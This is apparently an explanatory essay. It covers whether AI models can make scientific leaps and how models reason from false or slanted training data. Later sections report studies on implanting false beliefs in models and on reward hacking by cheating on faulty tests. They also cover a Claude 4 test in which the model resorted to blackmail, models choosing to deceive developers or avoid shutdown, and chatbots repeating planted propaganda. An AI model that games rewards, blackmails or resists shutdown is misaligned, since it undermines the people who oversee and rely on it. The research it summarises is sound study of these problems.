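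The method relies on the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems, that a learner has to favour some patterns over others to go beyond its data. Vafa and colleagues repeatedly fit a model to small artificial data sets and look at what it predicts for inputs outside them. The model should treat two inputs alike if they represent the same physical situation, and usually differently if they don't.

Models that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards were different. In training, they had only needed to predict the legal moves.

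The orbit model didn't need Newton's law either. Johannes Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses before Newton explained why, and anyone who can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict its future ones. Accurate predictions of position therefore can't show whether a model uses Newton's law or a fitted ellipse. Questions about forces can, because the ellipse doesn't provide them.

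Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, identified several reasons for the failure and changed the training accordingly. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every interval as a separate word, so at the start of training it had no information about which intervals were next to each other. Even after 20 billion tokens of data, the map of space it had learned was so rough that a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud, which left the model little chance of discovering a law that depends on distance.

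Liu and colleagues gave their model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which made nearby points similar. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, so the researchers added random noise to the training data to make the model more robust. With these two changes, it learned to predict orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. To get it to use Newton's laws instead, they also had to limit how much of the past it could use.

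A short memory helps because of the way Newton's laws work. Over a small time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration comes from the sun's pull. A model that is given only the latest positions has little of the orbit to fit a curve to, but it can still calculate the pull. When Liu and colleagues restricted the model in this way, they found that it represented Newtonian forces internally.

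The restriction assumes that the near future depends only on the recent past. It contains no formula for gravity, and a reasoner could sensibly try it on many other problems. But Liu and colleagues knew that it holds for Newton's mechanics, and they recognized the right law because they already knew it. Gravity at a given distance from the sun was also the same in all their simplified orbits. The experiments show how much a suitable prior can help a model, but not how it could choose that prior by itself.

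### Can a language model make Einstein's leap?

Hassabis's colleague Tom Zahavy thinks current language models could not have invented general relativity. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction proposes a new cause or rule to explain something surprising.

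Zahavy argues that induction could not have led to general relativity because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it needs axioms to start from. Einstein therefore had to leap to new axioms, and Zahavy thinks he did so by imagining what a person would feel in free fall or in an accelerating lift. A language model has only read about falling and has never felt or simulated it.

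According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can explain an observation by choosing a plausible cause from known candidates, as a doctor does with symptoms. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has put into words. To address this, he suggests letting AI systems act in simulated worlds, where they could in effect cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

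He also concedes that a modern model could plausibly deduce general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and could notice that the constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's idea of time. Such a model might even have saved Einstein two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's theory for weak gravity.

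Given these concessions, a model could pass Hassabis's test mainly by doing what Zahavy says models can do, because Einstein's idea about acceleration and gravity was published four years before the test's 1911 cutoff. Zahavy could still maintain that the model hadn't made the leap.

Even if Newton's theory had left no error to explain, a reasoner could have found a clue in the old texts by looking for unexplained coincidences, such as the match between inertial and gravitational mass. An object's inertial mass is its resistance to acceleration, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls it. Experiments had shown that the two are equal to within about one part in a billion. If a theory allows any ratio between them, such a close match has a probability of perhaps one in a billion, so the match provides about 30 bits of evidence for a theory that requires them to be equal.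 This didn't settle the matter, because a Newtonian could add the equality as an assumption. Mercury's orbit also provided evidence, because it counted against Einstein's 1913 theory and supported his final one.

Other critics doubt that a reasoner needs a body. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that the imagined lift isn't necessary, but a model with a 1911 cutoff couldn't take Feynman's route because quantum field theory didn't exist yet. Farmer suggests that some leaps involve recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same, which may need only a good diagram. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass could be an example.

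Balani and Panda add the case of Max Planck. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate an infinite amount of energy at high frequencies. In 1900 Planck avoided this result by assuming that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

E = hν,

where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. He needed no bodily experience to think of it. This is a good counterexample to Zahavy's explanation, though not to his claim that models can't make such leaps.

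Their own explanation is less convincing. They argue that a reasoner gives up a rule only when being wrong carries a physical penalty, and that a model whose weights no longer change faces none. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal questions became harder, while the uncertainty in its output hardly changed. These results are evidence of misplaced confidence, but they don't show that a reasoner must be penalized for its mistakes before it can think of a new rule.

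Shalyt and colleagues think the main difficulty is choosing among ideas. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles. By July 2026, they write, AI had made discoveries of the first two kinds but had produced no new framework. They don't attribute this to a lack of creativity, since AI systems had already found surprising mathematical results, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. New ideas are easy to generate in a large enough space of possibilities, they point out, but a physicist has to judge which of them is worth years of work.

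People rarely write down how they make this judgement, so language models have little text to learn it from. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* similarly says that AI systems lack "taste", a sense of where questions come from and why they matter. Shalyt and colleagues add that training rewards answers that agree with the consensus, whereas Einstein held on to unusual ideas about relativity for a decade. On this account, models lack information that most books leave out, but might acquire it through practice. Shalyt and colleagues suggest letting models propose principles, work out the consequences with algebra software and discard the failures.

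Mullainathan's view of AI mathematics also weakens the claim that models can't form new concepts. 张 reports that when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the proof introduced some small new abstractions. But he also noted that the proof combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he didn't compare it to Einstein's leap. Zahavy limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences.

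### Rare examples and new discoveries

Most discoveries, such as finding a new material similar to known ones, are more modest than general relativity, and researchers can test models on hundreds of them at once. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) links success at such tasks to the monofact rate, the share of training documents whose fact occurs only once.

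Kalai and Vempala had used this rate to show how often a calibrated model must state falsehoods. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, which would make discovery almost impossible. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop this assumption for the frontier of possible truths, a limited set of statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. The frontier might include an unknown compound of familiar elements, but it would not include a random string of chemical symbols.

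Suppose every statement on the frontier has a one in four chance of being true, given the training data. A model that makes statements from the frontier can then expect three falsehoods for every discovery, whichever statements it chooses. If the probabilities already account for everything in the data, more thinking can't improve this ratio, and the model would have to test its statements to do better.

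The main theorem limits discovery, meaning the expected share of a model's output that consists of true statements from the frontier. With high probability,

discovery ≤ β × (monofact rate + miscalibration + sampling error).

There is also a minimum:

discovery ≥ α × (1 − s) × (monofact rate − miscalibration − small corrections),

where s is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. Suppose the monofact rate is 20%, α is 10%, β is 30% and s is one half. For a perfectly calibrated model with plenty of data, discoveries would make up between 1 and 6% of the output. A high monofact rate therefore allows more discoveries as well as more falsehoods, because both come from the part of the world that the training data haven't covered.

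Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In the first task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal's structure that didn't reveal its composition. It had to give the material's exact formula. The training examples came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the second task, the model saw a 200-letter stretch of DNA and had to find the single edit that would produce a given level of activity in three types of cell.

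For each task, they built training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. They counted a material as a monofact if no other example used the same set of elements, and a DNA sequence as a monofact if it shared no more than 150 letters with any other example. In both tasks and for both models, discoveries increased steadily with the monofact rate. On new materials from the same database version as the training data, false answers also increased, as the theory predicts.

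With higher reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b made more discoveries at every monofact rate, but it still did better when the rate was higher. Repeating the same training data three or five times removed this trend, apparently because it made the model's confidence less accurate. Training on DNA alone gave poor results on materials, whatever the monofact rate. Adding DNA examples to the materials data helped somewhat, though unevenly, when many of those examples were monofacts.

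A high monofact rate might simply mean more varied data, so the researchers also held the number of element sets fixed at 5,000 in 10,000 examples. Discoveries still increased as the monofact rate rose from 0 to 40%. However, every set had two examples at a rate of 0%, while at 40%, 4,000 sets had one each and the other 1,000 had six. The model may have learned more from seeing six materials made of the same elements than from seeing two. The experiments give good evidence that the make-up of the training data affects discovery, but they don't isolate the monofact rate as the cause.

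The discoveries were of a familiar kind. The models had the form of the answer and the criterion for success in advance, whereas Einstein had to decide which problem to solve.

### Small models, leaks and helpful prompts

A model trained only on old texts is more likely to fail if it is small or the texts are badly scanned, and more likely to succeed if modern text leaks into its training data or its prompts contain hints. Machina Mirabilis failed despite the hints in its prompts, but it was so small that its failure is weak evidence about what a strong reasoner could do. If a larger model succeeded, its makers would have to rule out leaks before crediting its reasoning, because a single modern footnote about Einstein could be enough to point it towards curved space.

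The orbit experiments had no such leaks, and nobody told the original model which law to look for. They are therefore the best evidence here that a model can predict accurately without finding a simple law. But these transformers were trained only on coordinates, so the results don't show what a model trained on centuries of physics writing could do.

Leaks and hints are easier to control than size. Testers could ask a model about events just after its cutoff, and discard it if it answered too many correctly. They could give the model every known puzzle of the period, including those that turned out to have dull explanations, so that the prompt didn't single out the important one. People who didn't know which theory they were looking for could then choose the model's best answer.

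The limited amount of old text is a harder problem because language models learn much of their reasoning skill from the same text as their facts. By the estimate of talkie's makers, even a trillion tokens of old text would produce only a model like the first ChatGPT, which was far weaker than the systems that settled open mathematical problems in 2026. Training on computer-generated puzzles, random programs and machine-checkable proofs might improve a model's reasoning without teaching it later facts. The mathematics would have to be limited to what Einstein could have known, since a modern textbook on curved spaces may well mention gravity.

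## Reasoning from false or slanted information

A model trained only on old texts would learn their mistakes along with their facts. Most physicists of the 1890s believed that light travels through an ether. A model that had read only their books would have good reason to believe it too, so its mistake would not necessarily be due to bad reasoning.

### A thinker deceived by a demon

René Descartes imagined a demon that could deceive him about everything he perceived. In the 1980s the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen adapted this idea to describe someone who has the same experiences as you and reasons the same way, except that a demon produces all her experiences. When you see a tree, she seems to see one too, but there is no tree in front of her. Almost everything she believes about her surroundings is false, yet many people feel that her beliefs are as justified as yours.

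The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains that this intuition causes trouble for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Her eyesight almost never produces true beliefs, so some reliabilists accept that her beliefs are unjustified. Others judge her methods by how well they would work in a normal world, or say that her beliefs are justified only in a weak sense. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* argues that you have evidence she lacks, because publicly known facts about the world count as evidence and she knows none. It still concludes that deceived thinkers are often in a position to have justified beliefs.

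Whether or not we call her beliefs "justified", she can't discover the deception by reasoning better. You have the same experiences she does, so any argument from them that led her to suspect a demon would lead you to suspect one too, and you would be wrong.

Less thorough deception is easier to analyse. Suppose a laboratory tests for a disease that half its patients have, and always reports the opposite of the truth. Each report still carries a full bit of information, because a doctor who knows about the fault can reverse the result and always be right. A doctor who trusts the laboratory will always be wrong, although she could be right half the time by tossing a coin. Since both doctors receive the same reports, the harm comes from the second doctor's false assumption about how the laboratory produces them.

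### Levy's defence of people with bad beliefs

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks something similar happens to people who reject vaccines or deny climate change. *Believing badly ain't so bad*, a commentary on his work, gives his working definition of a bad belief as one that is unjustified, conflicts with what the relevant authorities believe, and is held even though better evidence is widely available or the person knows that the authorities disagree.

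Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, argues that people with bad beliefs are much more rational than most psychologists and philosophers suppose. Nobody can check climate science alone, so everyone has to rely on others. Levy says in Macquarie University's *New book upends thinking on why people have 'bad beliefs'* that he also got his own beliefs from people he trusts. In his view, people are rational if they respond properly to the evidence they have, so even a rational person will form false beliefs if that evidence is poor. He therefore wants to improve people's information environment more than their reasoning, for instance by making it harder to pose as an expert.

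A review of Levy's *Bad Beliefs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he can't easily call the same belief both bad and rational. If climate sceptics already have the evidence against their view, a lack of evidence can't excuse them.

This is a good objection to Levy's definition, but his main idea can survive it. Suppose someone knows what climate scientists say but believes they would say it whether or not it was true. Their statements would then give her no reason to change her mind. But the question then becomes how she came to distrust the scientists, and she may have reasoned badly about that.

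### What gives bad information away

A contradiction is the clearest warning that some information is false. Two parents with blood group O almost never have a child with group AB, so if a family's medical records list these blood groups, one of the records is probably wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which record is wrong, and a reader who has seen only the child's record won't notice it.

Knowing a source's motive also helps in judging how much its claims count as evidence. Suppose a company would call its product safe 99% of the time if the product were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. Its assurance then favours safety by only 1.1 to 1. An admission of danger would favour danger by 10 to 1, because the company would make it 10% of the time if the product were dangerous and 1% of the time if it were safe.

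Slanted information is harder to detect than false information because every statement in it may be true. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of appearing to succeed by luck. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is 64%. If one does and the company publishes only that trial, a careful reader will find no error in the report and no contradiction with anything else in print. To judge the drug correctly, she needs to know about the other 19 trials, which she can't infer from the published one.

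### Ten reports or one report ten times

Independent sources are a strong protection against error, but only if they really are independent. Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1,000 before anyone reports it, and that each report favours the claim by 4 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4 for each independent report. Ten of them give

4¹⁰ / 1,000 = 1,048,576 / 1,000,

or about 1,049 to 1 in favour. If nine of the reports merely copy the tenth, the odds rise only to 4 to 1,000, which is 250 to 1 against. The ten reports may look exactly the same in both cases, so a reader who can't see the copying can't tell which calculation applies.

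She can still allow for both possibilities. Suppose each source would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, which gives the ratio of 4 to 1. Her conclusion then depends on how likely she thought copying was before she saw that all ten reports agreed.

| Chance that nine sources copy the tenth | Odds after ten matching reports |
|---|---|
| None | 1,049 to 1 in favour |
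| 1 in 1,860 | about even |
| 1% | about 17 to 1 against |
| 10% | about 113 to 1 against |
| Certain | 250 to 1 against |

When ten sources make the same claim, even a 1% chance that they copied it removes most of the evidence their agreement would otherwise provide. Ten independent sources would all make the same false claim only about one time in ten million, so if the claim is false, copying is by far the most likely explanation for their agreement.

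Additional matching reports can make a claim less likely. If there is a 1% chance that all the sources copy one, 30 matching reports leave the odds at about 217 to 1 against the claim, making it much less likely than it was after ten. Independent sources that are right 80% of the time should sometimes disagree, so perfect agreement among 30 of them is a sign of copying. To restore the reports' weight as evidence, the reader has to find out where they came from. Shared spelling mistakes or a shared odd detail would suggest a common origin, but a careful copier would leave neither.

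### False pages and search engines

Propagandists have built networks of websites that exploit this weakness. According to The Decoder, the Pravda network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites designed to flood the internet with disinformation. Suppose all 150 carried the same claim and a reader treated them as independent. Even if she thought each site favoured the claim by only 1.1 to 1, she would wrongly multiply its odds by about 1.6 million.

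NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tests how AI assistants handle it. In August 2025 it asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder reports that six repeated the invented story as fact, and that one, Perplexity, cited social media posts as credible sources. Searching may have made this mistake more likely, because honest news outlets rarely report things a politician didn't say.

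NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots failed to counter claims from the Pravda network 24% of the time, counting cases in which they gave no answer. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, tested in January 2026 on ten false claims in the news, repeated them more than 28% of the time.

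These figures show that assistants still repeat planted falsehoods, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them, because NewsGuard picks claims that are already spreading. The figures also don't separate what the chatbots found online from what they had learned in training. The two audits used different claims and counted failures differently, so comparing them doesn't show that the problem is growing.

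### Errors that agree with one another

Language models learn from text full of contradictory answers, yet they often favor the correct one. To investigate why, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in some versions of the data, while in others a single false rule produced the errors in every problem of a given type.

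Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the incorrect ones the procedure could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution a 50% share. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, while smaller models did not favor it. With the consistent false rules, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. It fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

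The models modestly favoured the truth when the errors were random, but usually not when the errors followed a rule. One exception was a simple false rule for multiplication, where the models still favoured the correct rule, with a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov had expected models to favour whichever answers were easier to compress, but two experiments designed to confirm this explanation did not.

These models had no information beyond the problems, so they had nothing that could contradict a false rule. A large language model has far more information to check a claim against.

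### Training a model on false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether such knowledge protects a model. They chose 24 false facts, and for each one they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The false facts were of four kinds:

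- Events after the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Blatant errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

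The researchers said a model "believed" a statement if it treated the statement as it treats things it learned in ordinary training. To test this, they gave the models tasks in which the false fact mattered only indirectly. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally used the false facts in these tasks, though less reliably when the facts were blatantly wrong.

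The researchers then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another AI model argue against it for four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, and the trained models often tried to convince the other model of them. The blatant falsehoods were much more fragile. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

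Two quicker methods worked less well. Stating the false fact in the prompt could get a model to use it, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Directly editing the weights that link a subject to a fact about it performed poorly on almost every test.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false facts and encouraged it to look for contradictions. No method of making it think longer consistently weakened its belief in them. In one answer, the model wrote that baking cakes at 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

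That answer shows the model still had the correct information, so missing knowledge can't explain the mistake. Slocum and colleagues suspect that developers' training methods give models little reason to criticise their own firm beliefs. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself beyond that, though a better reasoner might make more use of the extra tokens.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. In the strictest version of this test, the classifiers identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the false events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. No general method of inspecting a model could be guaranteed to catch a falsehood that fits everything else the model contains.

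A false fact's plausibility to the original model was a good predictor of success, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most tests. This helps explain why the law of gravity was a difficult case. A change to that law affects orbits, tides and satellites, so it conflicts with much of what the model has learned, whereas a change to one man's golf career affects little else. The invented documents also have to agree with one another. Changing how credible their sources looked had little effect, but using many kinds of document made the models much better at applying a false fact elsewhere.

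### Beliefs that pass every interview

Later experiments make it less clear that a model which passes these tests believes a fact in the ordinary sense. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used documents about thousands of false facts to train one small model to accept any fact that appeared in a special part of its prompt. They then tested it on facts it hadn't seen. The model acted on such a fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers to simple questions before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. But it gave in to a sceptical user more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

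The single-fact models had a different weakness. They became worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones, including some that appeared nowhere in their training. The model that took its facts from the prompt kept most of this ability.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an implanted belief that passed the tests but did not affect later learning as intended. The study examined reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can also start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even in a debate, and approved of its own attempts at it.

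Next they trained the model on programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. If it had really come to see cheating as harmless, learning to cheat should not have made it misbehave more in other ways. But its scores for misbehaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for a model that had never seen the documents. A short instruction during training that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

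Training on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views worked as intended, and the model didn't already have that link. The researchers conclude that such training can add a new association more easily than replace an old one. A model's answers to questions about a belief are therefore weak evidence of how the belief will affect what it learns next.

### Models that refuse to believe the date

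Language models can also reject true information because it conflicts with what they have learned. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had no internet connection at first, rejected his statement that it was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as complaining of "temporal shock".

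*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes another case, in which the model edited a newsletter about recent events in AI. A summary of its reasoning showed that it treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". Users had complained about earlier versions too. In the forum discussion *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one wrote that Gemini models either insisted that 2025 was in the future or treated anything newer than their knowledge as a mistake.

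A reader in another discussion, *Gemini's hypothetical present*, suggested that Google's efforts to protect the model from manipulation might be responsible. Attackers often try to take control of a model by convincing it of strange things about its situation, so a model that has learned to resist them may also reject strange claims that are true.

The training data are another possible explanation. In text written before 2025, any passage that described 2025 as the present was fiction, a forecast or a mistake. A model that learned this rule would have been right about its training data but wrong for almost every later user. Better reasoning could have corrected the error without a search. Developers release models months after the training data end, and people then use them for a year or more. Those facts were available to the model and should have been enough for it to conclude that the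 year was probably no longer 2024.

A model that believed everything users told it about recent events would be easy to fool. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) took 240 false claims about events after a model's cutoff and sorted them by what the model could use to judge them. General knowledge was enough to assess 122 of the claims, but the model had no basis for judging 108. The proportion it had no basis to judge was between 55 and 63% for several events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. It was only 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, because conspiracy theories about the forum were circulating before the cutoff.

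Plausibility is a poor guide to whether news is true. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events from after a model's training cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and invented versions in which they didn't happen. The false versions seemed more plausible to the model, which had only earlier information.

A model that lacks information can say that it doesn't know. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models with questions about events that nobody could have predicted. For events after the models' apparent training cutoffs, the share of questions they declined to answer ranged from 13% for a small Gemma 3 model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the models lacked the answers, so the difference mostly reflects how developers trained them to handle uncertainty.

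### Training text about AI

Text about AI can influence a model in a way that text about cakes can't, because the model is itself an AI. If a model learns from stories that AI systems betray people, and then acts as it predicts an AI system would act, it can end up betraying people and making the claim true.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first model learned from ordinary text. The second and third received the same text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The fourth model's text had most discussion of AI removed. Each model then chose, in thousands of scenarios, between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such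 as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| With added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |
| With most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

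The invented documents described situations like those in the questions based on articles, so the results for the textbook questions are better evidence of a general effect. On the textbook questions, the good examples helped a great deal and the bad ones made no difference. The advantage of the good examples persisted after further training in how to be a helpful and safe assistant. When prompted to be helpful and safe, the model trained on the good examples then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this further training.

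Choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in a real situation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes trying to repeat the effect in a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini, using about 340 million tokens of the same documents. After training in mathematical reasoning and programming, the model given good examples still did somewhat better on the original questions than the one given bad examples. In more realistic conversations, the two behaved about equally well, and on most tests they matched or beat a model that had read neither set of examples. In tests where the models carried out tasks, the documents made no significant difference on average. Reading about misbehaviour of any kind may have made the issue more familiar to the models.

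In a test scenario, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that this happened largely because the model's safety training had gaps, so it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Such text is a plausible cause, but human characters in fiction also commit blackmail to save themselves, so stories about AI may not be the only source.

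Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were supposed to follow. Two models later given the same training could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents described.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few clear examples can reverse this effect. Their models had to choose which ship to send on a trading run. They trained one on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced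 by cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

Bayes' rule can help explain this, though a neural network needn't follow it exactly. The original examples fitted both motives equally well, so they couldn't change the preference that the documents had created. The 164 new examples did distinguish between the motives. If each favoured profit by only 2 to 1, and all were independent, together they would favour it by about 10⁴⁹ to 1. Although the model's choices had changed, in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed the charter.

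## Withholding knowledge from an AI system to make it safer

Tice and colleagues changed how a model behaved by removing most discussion of AI from its training text. Developers can also remove text to limit what a model can do. If a system's conclusions can't go beyond its information, a system that lacks the facts needed to make a biological weapon can't explain how to make one, however well it reasons.

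This argument needs three things to be true:

1. The knowledge is really absent from the system, and not just hard to get out of it.
2. The system can't infer the knowledge from what remains.
3. Nobody supplies the knowledge later, and the system doesn't find it for itself.

Most safety training teaches a finished model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, explains that such training can be fragile, which has led researchers to try filtering the training data instead. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies.

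### Removing a subject from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that people could misuse. They measured the effect with questions on related but harmless topics, so they never had to test for dangerous knowledge itself.

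The filter used a list of specialist terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, passed those documents to a second program that could recognise ordinary biology, and removed only about half as many. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

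It was difficult to measure what the models didn't know, because always picking the longest of the four answers on the standard multiple-choice test gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In another version of the test, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, though not as far as with the best methods of suppressing knowledge after training. The filtering did no measurable harm to the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

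A low score may only mean that a model can't recall what it has stored, so testing how easily the knowledge comes back is more informative. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with one trained on the unfiltered data and then trained further to scramble its internal activity on the subject. Routine training on unrelated text soon undid the scrambling, so the knowledge must still have been stored in the model. The filtered models showed no more knowledge of the subject after the same training than before it.

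The filtered models also resisted deliberate attempts to teach them the subject, lasting 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed in less than a tenth of that training. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't much in absolute terms. They expect good teaching material to be harder to get than computing power.

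They also tried adding false versions of the removed documents, much as Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs about cakes and gravity. This did little to protect the models and often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on facts. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise information to be rude or to go along with a bad request, whereas a technical fact appears in only a few documents. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

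### What filters leave behind

A filter that catches 99% of 10,000 documents on a subject still misses 100, and the more a model learns from each example, the more those 100 matter. Fragments of a subject can also remain in documents about other things. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was trained on English web pages but picked up some basic French because some of those pages quoted a sentence or two of it.

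Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to solve this problem by removing individual words from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. After filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored at about chance on medical exam questions, and its answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct. Its performance in biology and other subjects did not noticeably decline.

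They also expressed the effect in computing power. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents reduced the equivalent computation by a factor of only about 30. For models trained in this way, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so a factor of 7,000 means the equivalent ordinary model would be about 84 times smaller, with some 20 million parameters.

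The factor grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter a large model. However, it compares filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still have more medical knowledge than a smaller filtered model. Safety depends on how much knowledge the filtered model has, and leading models are hundreds of times larger than the ones in this experiment.

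### Inferring a fact from what remains

If a filter removes every statement of an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, a model usually can't work that fact out from the remaining text. Other facts leave evidence in the remaining text, and a model that reasons better can conclude more from it. A filter that was good enough for one model may therefore fail for a later one trained on the same data.

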